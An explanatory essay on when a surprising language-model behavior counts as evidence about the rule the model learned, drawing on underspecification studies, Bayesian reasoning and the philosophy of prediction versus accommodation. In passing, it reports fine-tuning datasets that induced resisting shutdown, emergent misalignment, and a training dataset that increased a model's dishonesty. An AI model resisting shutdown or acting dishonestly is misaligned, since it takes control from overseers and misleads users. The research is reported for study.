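# When an Unpredicted Model Behavior Counts as Evidence About Its Generalization

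## What does it mean to say that nobody predicted a model's behavior?

In machine learning, generalization is how a trained model behaves on inputs that its training did not cover, together with the learned rule that produces this behavior. Developers of language models are sometimes surprised by how a model generalizes. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose training included corrections of false claims about inventors, and which later denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Such a surprise may show which rule the model learned, or only that the people testing it had poor expectations. The difference matters for AI safety because much of the evidence about how a model will act after release comes from how it acted in tests.

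### What training leaves open

A language model is a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers called weights to turn input text into output text. Engineers do not write the rules that the network follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a system into stages. During pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. For a language model, the task is usually to guess the next word of a text. Post-training then adapts the resulting base model for use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller dataset, often one of prompts paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalize the ones they do not.

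Each of these datasets is finite, so many rules fit it equally well but differ on other inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied a toy version of this problem by training small networks to answer yes or no to strings of opening and closing brackets. Under an equal-count rule, the answer is yes if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

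The two rules agreed on all million strings in the training set. For example, both accept `(())` and reject `(()))`. They disagree on `)(`, which the equal-count rule accepts because it has one bracket of each kind, and the nesting rule rejects because the closing bracket comes first. Nothing in the training data favors either answer.

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks on this task, varying their size and training settings. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. On strings like `)(`, most fell into two groups, one for each rule. Among networks with two or three layers, the outcome depended partly on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the starting weights, among other things.

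A string like `)(` is an out-of-distribution input here, meaning that it comes from a different process than the training data. The claim that a particular network learned the nesting rule is a hypothesis about generalization, because the rule it learned affects how it behaves on new inputs. Philosophers call the general situation, in which several theories fit the same data, the underdetermination of theory by data. Machine learning researchers usually call it underspecification, and *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines its degree by the number of ways to fit the training data that yield different answers out of distribution.

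D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem beyond toy examples, in all four areas they examined: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and models of health records. Models that scored equally well on held-out data behaved differently on specially designed tests, even when only the random seed differed. The researchers distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data contain a misleading clue that does help the model. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Identically trained networks should all share that kind of defect, but when the data don't determine which rule a model learns, an unexpected behavior may appear in one training run and not in the next.

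More data, or more varied data, can close some of the gap. A small training set may lack the counterexamples that would separate the intended rule from competing rules, as *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) points out. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models on examples pairing particular tokens (words or symbols) with particular roles, at varying strengths, and then tested them with the pairing reversed. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens with the strongest pairing failed the test, but models trained on a larger vocabulary passed it at every pairing strength.

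The lightning-rod case has the same structure in ordinary English. Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, was trained on a dataset that included about 250 questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each with an answer denying the premise. Those examples fit the rule "deny the premise if it is false" and the rule "deny the premise of any question in this form" equally well. The two rules lead to different answers on the question about Franklin, whose premise is true, and Tülu 3 denied the premise. When Murray and colleagues retrained models either without the denials or with added questions of the same form whose premises were true, the models denied fewer true facts. This is good evidence that the lack of such counterexamples helped cause the behavior.

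### Prior probability and likelihood

Saying what a behavior is evidence for requires two notions from probability theory. The prior probability of a hypothesis is the probability a person gives it before learning a particular result. The likelihood, as Metcalf (2022) explains in *Bayesianism*, is how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true. The two are easy to confuse because people use "likely" for both in everyday speech.

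Suppose an evaluator thinks a bracket network is equally likely to have learned either rule, so each hypothesis has a prior of 0.5. The evaluator gives the network `)(` and it answers yes. Trained networks sometimes make mistakes, so let the likelihood of this answer be 0.99 under the equal-count hypothesis and 0.01 under the nesting hypothesis. The answer strongly favors equal counting. Data support a hypothesis whose truth would make them probable, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* places at the center of the theorem's use in the theory of evidence.

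The evaluator can also calculate how probable a yes was before the test, without assuming either rule. This is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors: 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, so a yes is no more surprising than a no.

### Four meanings of "unpredicted"

Reports of surprising model behavior usually say that nobody predicted it. The phrase covers at least four situations, which imply different things about the evaluators.

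#### No one made a forecast

Owain Evans, who directs the research nonprofit TruthfulAI, gives an example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. His team fine-tuned a model to answer with 19th-century names that are no longer used when asked to name a bird. The model began to act as if it lived in that century. When asked about a recent invention, it might name the electric telegraph. The team discovered this by accident while studying something else.

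In this case, nobody recorded a forecast that could fail. Evans thinks it was reasonable not to expect the effect, and he may well be right, but the lack of a forecast does not show how hard it would have been to make one. A hypothesis can also imply the behavior even if nobody predicted it. *State of the field*, a review of the philosophical debate, reports that philosophers now mostly ask whether a result was used to construct a theory (if not, it is "use-novel") and give less weight to whether anyone knew of the result beforehand.

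#### People forecast something else

This is a stronger claim, and evaluators can measure it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to produce thousands of fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in some unrelated way. One consists of everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism by apologizing repeatedly. When three language models read this dataset and had to pick its effect from a list, all three picked the wrong one.

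People also found the task hard. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 of the datasets and chose which of eight behaviors each dataset they saw would produce. They were right in 63% of trials. Most datasets produced several of the eight behaviors, so random guessing would have scored 50%. On the same datasets, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials, though some of that margin came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets induced. When only the behavior that the search had targeted counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model scored 57%, while random guessing would have scored 12.5%.

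A dataset's effect on a model can be "unpredicted" for one evaluator and not for another, even though the model is the same. Someone who failed to predict the intended behavior may also have correctly predicted a different one, as many of the answers that missed the intended behavior named another that the data also produced.

Evans also mentions a failed forecast of this kind. Before his team made public its finding of emergent misalignment (broad harmful behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task), people in a small survey predicted what would happen, and they did not expect that result.

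#### A stated theory made the behavior improbable

Here the expectation comes from a written theory. In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Earlier work had found "scaling laws", regular relations between a model's size and its performance, but these did not predict the jump. Anyone who expected performance on a task to improve smoothly with model size would have thought a score of 80% unlikely.

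People may fail to predict a behavior because they made a wrong assumption about measurement. Suppose that an answer has four digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right, and that errors in different digits are independent. A model that gets each digit right half the time then scores about 6%, since 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. One that gets each digit right 95% of the time scores about 81%, so steady improvement on individual digits looks like a sudden jump in correct answers. Krakauer and colleagues report that a later study found that some sudden abilities become gradual under more continuous measures, though other researchers doubt that this holds generally. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the dispute has relied entirely on benchmark curves, and an abrupt curve is not enough to show that a model's internal organization has changed.

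So even when a clear theory fails, the failure doesn't show which part of the theory was wrong. In the addition case, the mistake could be in the belief about how models improve or in the belief about how test scores reflect improvement.

#### No one had considered the possibility

The bracket experiment contains a case of this. Li and colleagues designed their test strings to separate the equal-count rule from the nesting rule, but a small group of networks followed neither. These networks output yes if the string began with an opening bracket and no if it began with a closing one. They output no for `)(`, as the nesting rule would, and yes for `())(`, as the equal-count rule would.

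An evaluator could reasonably have left this rule off the list, since it gives the wrong answer to half of the training strings whose correct answer is no. The networks avoided those errors on strings like those in training and fell back on the first symbol only out of distribution. Li and colleagues suspect that this fallback is left over from an early phase of training. An evaluator considering only two hypotheses would not have assigned this behavior any probability, high or low. Worse, if the only test string had been `)(`, the evaluator would have wrongly concluded, without any surprise, that the network had learned nesting.

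This sense can apply to a whole kind of behavior as well as to a rule. Ye and colleagues observe that a developer may not know to test for a side effect until it causes harm in the world. They cite the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which included a dataset of business skills that turned out to increase the model's dishonesty after deployment.

### Surprise and evidence

In all four senses, "unpredicted" describes a relation between a behavior and some evaluators, with the information and theories they had at the time. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) wrote in *Think Like Reality*, "Surprise exists in the map, not in the territory." The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim made the same point about events in general in *Reply to David L. Miller's Comments*, where they said that an event is predictable or unpredictable only relative to a body of information.

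Whether a behavior is evidence for one hypothesis about a model over its rivals depends on how probable each hypothesis makes the behavior. This is a different question from whether anyone predicted the behavior, and the bracket networks show how the two questions can have different answers.

Suppose a second evaluator, who is 99% sure that the network learned nesting, joins the one who was undecided between the rules. For the second evaluator, the probability of a yes to `)(` is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. If the network answers yes, the second evaluator is very surprised and the first is not. But the likelihoods of that answer are the same for both evaluators, 0.99 if the network counts and 0.01 if it nests, so the answer is equally strong evidence about the network whether or not anyone is surprised.

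Now suppose the test is a properly nested string of forty brackets, and the evaluator miscounts them and expects the network to answer no. The network answers yes. This may be as surprising as before, but both rules give yes for this string, so the answer reveals the evaluator's miscount without helping to decide between the rules.

The two relations are still connected. An expectation often comes from a hypothesis about the model, and if that hypothesis made the behavior improbable, the behavior is evidence against the hypothesis relative to any rival that made the behavior more probable. Yudkowsky advises discarding a hypothesis that keeps giving tiny probabilities to what happens. But a surprised evaluator still has to find out where the expectation came from, and how probable the behavior would be under each of the other rules that fit the training data. Tülu 3's answer about Franklin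 is probable under the rule "deny any premise in this form" but not under the rule "deny false premises". This difference makes the answer informative about what the model learned, and would do so even if every developer had expected the answer.

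## Does evidence count for more when it was predicted?

A behavior is equally likely under a given rule whether or not anyone expected it, but how a hypothesis came to fit the behavior may still matter. Suppose an evaluator sees a bracket network answer no to `)(` and yes to `())(`, and only then proposes that the network answers based on the first symbol. The evaluator built this hypothesis to fit both answers, which philosophers call accommodation. If the evaluator had proposed the same rule without using those answers, and the answers had agreed with it, the hypothesis would have predicted them. Predictivism is the view that a hypothesis gets more support from evidence it predicted than from evidence it accommodated.

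Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, illustrates the intuition with two financial advisers. Each has a theory that explains the price changes of the past five years, but one proposed it before those years and the other afterwards. Many people would rather hire the first. Barnes calls predictivism a paradox because it seems obvious in cases like this but makes the support for a theory depend on facts about the person who devised it.

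### From Whewell to Lakatos

The dispute grew out of an older argument over whether scientists may explain what they observe by things they cannot observe. In 1749 the physician David Hartley explained sleep, memory, taste and paralysis by vibrations in a fluid he supposed filled the brain and nerves. He argued that even without direct evidence of the fluid, the variety of things it explained counted in its favor. Critics replied that Ptolemy's astronomy and Galen's physiology could also be adjusted to fit all the known facts.

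In 1819 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition of the French Academy. Poisson, one of the judges, showed that the theory predicted a bright spot at the center of a small disk's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago ran the experiment and found the spot. William Whewell and John Herschel came to think that successes like this one separated legitimate hypotheses about unobservable things from theories like Hartley's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Whewell reasoned that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by chance, so a theory that does so must be true.

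John Stuart Mill disagreed. He wrote in 1843 that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers should put any weight on them. John Maynard Keynes agreed with Mill in 1921 and explained why predictivism looks right. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, while a hypothesis devised only to fit the data has nothing else in its favor. The early hypothesis therefore tends to be better supported, but the extra support comes from that other reason, so a mere guess gains nothing from being made before the data were seen.

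Karl Popper cared about whether a theory risked being wrong. He thought the followers of Marx and Freud could explain any event, because they could always adjust the explanation afterwards. In his view, a success should count only if people without the theory would have expected the opposite. He also held that no evidence can make a theory probable, so although he preferred predictions, he did not believe that they confirm a theory more strongly.

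Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole series of theories. In what he called a research programme, scientists keep a core of claims fixed and change their other assumptions when results go against their theory. Lakatos regarded the programme as progressive if these changes led to new facts, and as pseudoscientific to the extent that they did not.

### Kinds of novelty

Popper and Lakatos counted a result as novel only if nobody knew of it when the theory appeared. This criterion, called temporal novelty, makes the strength of evidence depend on when the result became known. Decades before Einstein published general relativity, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit slowly turns in a way that Newton's theory does not fully explain. Physicists still count general relativity's correct account of this motion as support for the theory.

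In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it did not belong to the problem that guided the hypothesis's construction. Gardner later named this problem-novelty and pointed out that Zahar's own example illustrated a different kind of novelty. Zahar claimed that Einstein did not use Mercury's known motion to construct his theory, which makes the motion use-novel. A fact may be use-novel without being problem-novel if a physicist sets out to explain it but arrives at a theory from other considerations, without adjusting the theory to fit it.

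Use-novelty is harder to check than the date of a result, because it depends on whether the theorist used the result to build the theory. *State of the field* notes that scholars still disagree about several of the standard historical cases, including Mercury's orbit. A theorist who knows of a result may also tailor a theory to it without noticing, so Gardner suggested that in practice a result should count as novel if the theorist did not know of it.

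On Alan Musgrave's account of novelty, a result supports a theory only if the best available rival does not also imply it. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, objects that this has strange consequences for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis. Newton's theory and Einstein's both account for it naturally. By Musgrave's standard, the precession therefore does not support Einstein's theory, and it supported Newton's in 1900 but stopped doing so as soon as Einstein's appeared. Worrall thinks the precession supports both theories and gives no reason to prefer either.

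Similarly, when a bracket network answers yes to a properly nested string, we can't tell from this whether it checks nesting or only counts brackets, but the answer supports both rules over the hypothesis that the network always answers no.

### The theorist's biography

Most philosophers in the debate settled on use-novelty. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever" do not seem to have any bearing on whether the theory is true. Musgrave had already pointed out that two scientists may reach the same theory by different routes, one using a certain result and the other not. If use-novelty matters, that result would support the theory as proposed by the scientist who didn't use it, but not as proposed by the one who did. Gardner noticed a practical problem as well. Scientists choosing between theories rarely know how their proposers arrived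 at them, and historians may work it out only long afterwards.

Many predictivists respond by giving up strong predictivism, the view that prediction is better than accommodation in itself. They defend weak predictivism instead, on which prediction is a sign of some other feature that makes a hypothesis more credible. If that is right, whether the theorist predicted the evidence bears only indirectly on the hypothesis, and an evaluator who can examine the other feature directly doesn't need to know it. Most of the recent debate is about what that feature might be.

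### Data that helped to build the hypothesis

Some philosophers have gone further than strong predictivism and claimed that the data used to construct a hypothesis give it no support, a view called the null support thesis. Ronald Giere defended it by arguing that such data could not have refuted the hypothesis, since the scientist would have made it fit whatever the data were.

Colin Howson replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its outcome. The experiment could have come out differently, and then the scientist would have proposed a different hypothesis. But the hypothesis the scientist did propose has fixed content, and a given set of data either agrees with it or does not.

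Howson's counterexample is an urn that contains an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone repeatedly draws a ticket, notes its color and puts it back. After 620 of 1,000 draws come up black, the person proposes that between 59% and 65% of the tickets are black. The hypothesis comes from the data, and by ordinary statistical standards the data support it well. Howson's *Reply to Hudson* (2007) gives a simpler example, in which a person takes every ball out of an urn, counts the colors and states the proportion. Deborah Mayo, who judges evidence by how severely it tests a hypothesis, also accepts that data can strongly support a hypothesis built from them.

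The inference from the 1,000 draws assumes that every draw has the same chance of being black. Evaluators often reason about models in this way. If a model denies the premise of 620 out of 1,000 questions chosen at random from a large collection, an evaluator can conclude that it would do the same for about 62% of the whole collection. But the evaluator can't tell from the count which rule produces the denials, or conclude anything about other kinds of questions.

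Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives another reason to reject the null support thesis. Suppose a hypothesis has predicted many results, and a scientist modifies it to fit one more. The scientist designed the new version to fit all of the results, old and new, so the thesis implies that it has no support, while the original, which fits fewer results, keeps all of its support. Few predictivists now defend the thesis.

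### Free parameters

Even if accommodated data can support a hypothesis, they can feel like weaker support than data it predicted. Howson builds on Keynes's explanation of this feeling, and a numerical example shows how Howson's explanation works.

Suppose that two general theories each have a prior probability of 5%, and that a certain result has a probability of 10% overall. The first theory implies the result. The second contains an adjustable quantity, or free parameter, with ten equally probable values, and it implies the result for only one of them. When the result occurs, Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of any hypothesis that implied it by 1/0.1, or ten:

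| Hypothesis | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| First theory | 5% | 50% |
| Second theory, with the value that fits | 0.5% | 5% |
| Second theory, with any value | 5% | 5% |

The first theory ends up ten times as probable as the fitted version of the second, even though the result multiplied both probabilities by the same factor. The fitted version was less probable from the start because it was one of ten variants that shared the 5%. Howson therefore thinks that prior probabilities explain the cases that seem to favor predictivism. He measures support by the increase in probability, and by that measure the first theory gains more, 45 percentage points against 4.5. He is willing to call this a virtue of prediction. But if the first theory had been implausible enough at the start, the fitted one would have gained more.

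John Worrall's account starts from the case in the last row of the table. The result has a probability of 10% if the second theory is true and 10% overall, so it does not change the probability of the general theory. It supports only the claim about the parameter's value. Worrall calls this conditional support, meaning that the result supports the fitted version only if there is independent reason to accept the general theory.

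One of his examples is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine this light through two slits and calculate the wavelength from the spacing of the light and dark bands. The bands then support the version of the theory with that wavelength, assuming the wave theory is true, but they are no evidence that light is a wave. If that version also implies the correct pattern for a single slit, the single-slit pattern supports both that version and the general theory.

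Fitting a theory to data is therefore not always a fault. Worrall mentions Adams and Leverrier, who built their theory to account for known irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. They took Newton's theory for granted and worked out that an unknown planet, Neptune, had to be disturbing the orbit.

In Worrall's account, the scientist's intentions hardly matter. He asks whether anyone needed the result to construct the theory, which is a question about how the theory and the result are related. For example, planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. This follows from the basic Copernican idea that we watch them from a moving Earth, whereas Ptolemy's followers had to add extra circles to the orbits to get the same effect. Worrall therefore says that Copernicus's theory predicted the backward motion, even though it had been known since antiquity, and that Ptolemy's accommodated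 it. He also thinks Fresnel's bright spot was important because it followed from the idea that light is a wave, not because nobody had seen it before.

Worrall's account is thus a weak form of predictivism that answers Leplin's objection, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. In *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl use a case from climate science to argue that the usual rule against using the same data both to calibrate a model and to confirm it is too crude.

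### Reliable methods

Patrick Maher argued that successful prediction matters because of what it shows about the method that produced the hypothesis. In a thought experiment from his *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), someone watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, which come out in no apparent order, then lists those outcomes and predicts heads on the 100th toss. In a second scenario, someone states all 100 outcomes before the first toss, including heads on the last, and the first 99 prove correct. Most people Maher asked gave heads on the 100th toss a probability of about one half in the first scenario and nearly one in the second.

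Let T be the full sequence of 100 outcomes, E the first 99 of them, and O the statement that the person received E before proposing T. Maher's predictivist claim is then

P(T | E and not O) > P(T | E and O).

The vertical line means "given". In words, T is more probable, given that E is true, if the person proposed T without having seen E.

The reason is that predicting E correctly is evidence that the person's method is reliable. Maher first assumes that the method is either perfectly reliable or no better than guessing. A guesser has a (1/2)⁹⁹ chance of getting 99 tosses right, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if the prior probability of a reliable method is only one in a trillion, 99 correct forecasts make it overwhelmingly probable that the person has one. Someone who has already seen the outcomes can repeat them with any method or none, so repeating them correctly gives no information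 about the next toss.

Prediction here is a sign of a reliable method, and Maher says its advantage disappears if we already know how reliable the method is. Howson warns that if enough computers print different sequences of tosses, one of them is certain to be right, and its success is no sign that it can predict the tosses. For ten tosses, 1,024 computers would be enough.

Maher also appeals to the history of the periodic table. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev claimed that gaps in his table belonged to undiscovered elements, and he described three of them in detail. Chemists were skeptical until someone found the first, gallium, and then the second, scandium. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before anyone found the third. His table had started with 62 elements, so the two discoveries added little to the amount of evidence. Maher concludes that chemists were impressed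 by the success of the predictions, which showed that looking for patterns among the elements was a good method.

This reading is open to doubt. Howson and Allan Franklin pointed out that the periodic law itself implied the new elements and that no other theory of the time did. The discovery of these elements was therefore improbable unless the law was true, which would make it strong evidence without appeal to Mendeleev's method. It is also unclear how much chemists were persuaded by the new elements and how much by the table's fit with the elements they already knew.

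Roger White builds on the idea of a reliable method by comparing a theorist to an archer, who may be better or worse at aiming at the truth. A theorist may have chosen a theory that fits the data either because they designed it to fit or because the process that led to the choice was a reliable guide to the truth. The fit is evidence of good aim unless the theorist designed the theory to fit.

White presents this as strong predictivism because he thinks the advantage would remain even for someone who knew all the evidence and background theory that the scientists had. Such a person would still be unsure how reliable the scientists' instruments and standards of reasoning were, and a successful prediction would be evidence that they were reliable. Dellsén nevertheless counts White among the weak predictivists. Which label fits depends on the definition, because White thinks the advantage of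 prediction survives full knowledge of the evidence but still treats a successful prediction as a sign of reliability.

Barnes focuses on the people who endorse a hypothesis rather than the person who constructs it. A scientist who commits to a hypothesis without relying on a particular result must have other reasons for doing so, and if the result then occurs, it supports those reasons as well. This matters most to an observer who can't judge the reasons directly but trusts the scientist. Barnes's account also allows for degrees, since a scientist risks more by endorsing a hypothesis confidently than by endorsing it hesitantly.

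### Hypotheses that fit too well

Other philosophers look for the difference in the hypothesis itself. Marc Lange changed the sequence in Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. It then hardly matters whether someone stated the sequence before or after the tosses, because anyone can see the pattern and expect it to continue.

Lange concludes that the important question is whether a hypothesis is an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims in which support for one lends no support to the others, such as "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number." A random-looking list of 100 outcomes seems to be another, so confirming the first 99 gives no support to the last. But if someone states the whole list in advance and gets the first 99 right, we begin to suspect that something we haven't noticed connects the outcomes. Lange thinks that scientists who build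 hypotheses to fit known data tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions, so accommodation is only a warning sign. Worrall later argued, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), that his own account explains both Maher's example and Lange's better than theirs do.

If nothing connected a model's odd answers, a list of them would be an arbitrary conjunction, and confirming that the model gives most of them would be no reason to expect the rest.

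Peter Lipton's explanation is that people who accommodate data are tempted to fudge. Chemists in the 18th century held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. When they found that some things gain weight as they burn, a few suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. This rescued the theory, but the assumption agreed with nothing else they knew. A scientist who could see such a flaw clearly would not need to ask whether a theory had predicted or accommodated the data. But Lipton argues that scientists are poor judges of their own fudging, so whether a theory predicted or accommodated its data is a useful sign of whether someone forced the fit.

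Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a more exact account of overfitting, one way a hypothesis can fit the data too well. Measurements contain random errors, so even a true theory will not match them perfectly. A curve that passes through every point fits the errors as well as the real pattern, so it will do badly on new data.

Hitchcock and Sober use a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that estimates how accurate a family of curves will be on new data. The formula takes the logarithm of the probability of the data under the best-fitting curve in the family and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose the data have a log probability of −20 under the best straight line, which has two parameters, and −15 under the best of a family of wavy curves with nine parameters. The scores are −22 and −24, so the straight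 line should do better on new data although it fits the old data worse.

They then imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor forms her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator forms hers from all of it. If we can see both theories and calculate their scores, it makes no difference how each scientist arrived at hers. If we can't see the theories, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. So prediction is again a sign that a theory was not overfit, but only in some situations. Accommodation is not always risky either, as when someone measures a desk and concludes that it is about 150 centimeters wide.

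Machine learning developers put themselves in Penny's position when they keep some data out of training and test the model on it. Doing so guards against overfitting in this sense, but it can leave open how the model will treat other inputs. The bracket networks all passed such a test and still disagreed about `)(`.

Some large neural networks fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data, which also complicates the link between simplicity and accuracy. *What is overfitting* (2021) observes that this is puzzling only if you expect simpler models to generalize better, and connects it to the debate over accommodation and the null support thesis.

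### An advantage for accommodation

All of these accounts give any advantage to prediction. Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage too, because data can be false. A scientist who already favors a hypothesis has a motive to invent or distort data that agree with it. A scientist who has no hypothesis yet lacks that motive, and can choose one to fit whatever the data turn out to be. Other things being equal, we should therefore be more confident that data are accurate when they were accommodated than when they were predicted.

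The distortion can be unintentional or deliberate. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected as a slight brightening of electric sparks. More than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect, although N-rays do not exist. Dellsén also cites the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suspected that someone had falsified Gregor Mendel's data on inheritance in peas because the data fitted Mendel's theory too closely. The theory implied a ratio of 3 to 1, and Mendel reported 3.01 to 1. In surveys of scientists, about 2% admitted to fabricating or altering data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

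To connect the accuracy of the data with the probability of the hypothesis, Dellsén uses a rule for learning from uncertain evidence called Jeffrey conditionalization. If H is the hypothesis and D the statement that the data are accurate, then

new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D).

Suppose H would have a probability of 0.8 if the data were accurate and 0.3 if they were not. If we are 98% sure that accommodated data are accurate, H has a probability of 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.79. If we are 90% sure that predicted data are accurate, H has a probability of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.75. The general proof assumes that predicted and accommodated data would affect H equally if we were certain of them, that accurate data would support H, and that we are more confident in the accommodated data.

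The last assumption can fail. Dellsén accepts that it does when people collected the data themselves, or when others could check the data so easily that cheating would be foolish. Many behaviors of openly available models are that easy to check, so the advantage of prediction should be small for them. The argument also seems to depend more on when the data were collected than on whether they were used to build the hypothesis. Dellsén defines prediction by use-novelty, which makes Mercury's orbit a prediction of general relativity, but nobody could have faked 19th-century observations to please Einstein. The danger arises when someone collects data after becoming attached to a hypothesis. Even a researcher with no hypothesis may benefit from reporting something startling.

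Dellsén does not reject weak predictivism. Prediction can be a sign of a good method, while accommodation is a sign of honest data. In most cases both considerations apply, and there is no obvious way to tell which is stronger. Syrjänen (2022) is more skeptical, concluding in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that novel predictions have at best modest advantages in limited circumstances, and that a larger amount of accommodated evidence can often outweigh these advantages.

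Weak predictivism seems the most defensible position. The urn example shows that accommodated data can be excellent evidence, and nearly every explanation of prediction's advantage involves something else that an evaluator could in principle examine directly. In practice evaluators often can't examine it, and then they benefit from knowing whether a hypothesis came before the evidence or was developed from it.

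### Hypotheses about a surprising behavior

A hypothesis devised in response to an unpredicted behavior can only accommodate it. The behavior may still support the hypothesis, but often in the conditional way that Worrall describes. Suppose the evaluator who saw a bracket network answer no to `)(` and yes to `())(` thinks the network decides such strings by looking at a single symbol. The two answers help to settle which symbol, but they are much weaker evidence for the general idea that it looks at only one, because the evaluator was free to choose the symbol that fitted.

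They don't even settle the choice completely. The rule "yes if the first symbol is an opening bracket" fits both answers, and so does the rule "yes if the second symbol is a closing bracket". Two more strings would separate these rules from each other and from the two that the researchers had in mind:

| Rule | Answer to `(()))(` | Answer to `))((` |
|---|---|---|
| First symbol is opening | yes | no |
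| Second symbol is closing | no | yes |
| Equal count | yes | yes |
| Nesting | no | no |

If the network answers yes and then no, the first-symbol hypothesis has predicted both answers, because nothing in it could be adjusted to fit them. This is true even though the hypothesis was originally devised to fit behavior already observed.

An unpredicted behavior can also be use-novel for an older hypothesis. Poisson derived the bright spot as an objection to Fresnel's theory, but its discovery supported the theory. Similarly, a hypothesis about what models learn from fine-tuning may imply a behavior that nobody had derived from it. If the researchers who proposed the hypothesis did not use that behavior to construct it, the behavior counts as a prediction of the hypothesis, even if it surprised them.

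Evaluators who search old papers for such a hypothesis need to check what it implied before the behavior appeared. The claim that fine-tuning can have broad effects fits almost any side effect. A reader who uses the observed behavior to narrow that claim to one particular effect has fitted a free parameter. With enough old hypotheses to choose from, one will also fit by luck, like the computer that happens to print the right tosses.

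## How much should a surprising behavior change beliefs about a model?

Once an evaluator has estimated how probable a behavior is under each hypothesis, Bayes' theorem turns these likelihoods into a change in belief.

### Comparing two hypotheses

The odds form of the theorem compares two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, after a result E:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

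The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an evaluator thinks a bracket network is four times as likely to have learned nesting as equal counting. The network then gives an answer that is 99 times as probable under equal counting as under nesting. The odds shift from 4:1 in favor of nesting to 99:4 in favor of equal counting.

The overall probability of the result, P(E), does not appear in this formula. In the usual form of the theorem, P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), the denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when we divide one posterior by another. If E were a thousand times less probable under every hypothesis, the hypotheses' posterior probabilities would not change. A low P(E) is therefore not evidence for any of them.

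Language models produce improbable answers all the time, because they usually pick each word partly at random. If each word of a 200-word answer had a probability of one half, the whole answer would have a probability of less than one in 10⁶⁰. An evaluator would still learn almost nothing from a bland answer that improbable, because its exact wording would be about equally improbable whatever rule the model had learned.

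### Improbable and surprising events

Baras, in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*, uses dice to distinguish improbable events from surprising ones. One die lands 1642346124 in ten rolls and another lands 5555555555. With fair dice, each sequence has a probability of (1/6)¹⁰, about one in 60 million, yet only the second makes us suspect something is wrong with the die.

The odds form explains why. Suppose the hypothesis that a die is loaded to always land on five has a prior probability of one in a million. Ten fives in a row are about 60 million times as probable under this hypothesis as with a fair die, so they raise the odds of loading to about 60 to 1. The other sequence contains no fives, so it rules out this hypothesis, even though it was just as improbable with a fair die.

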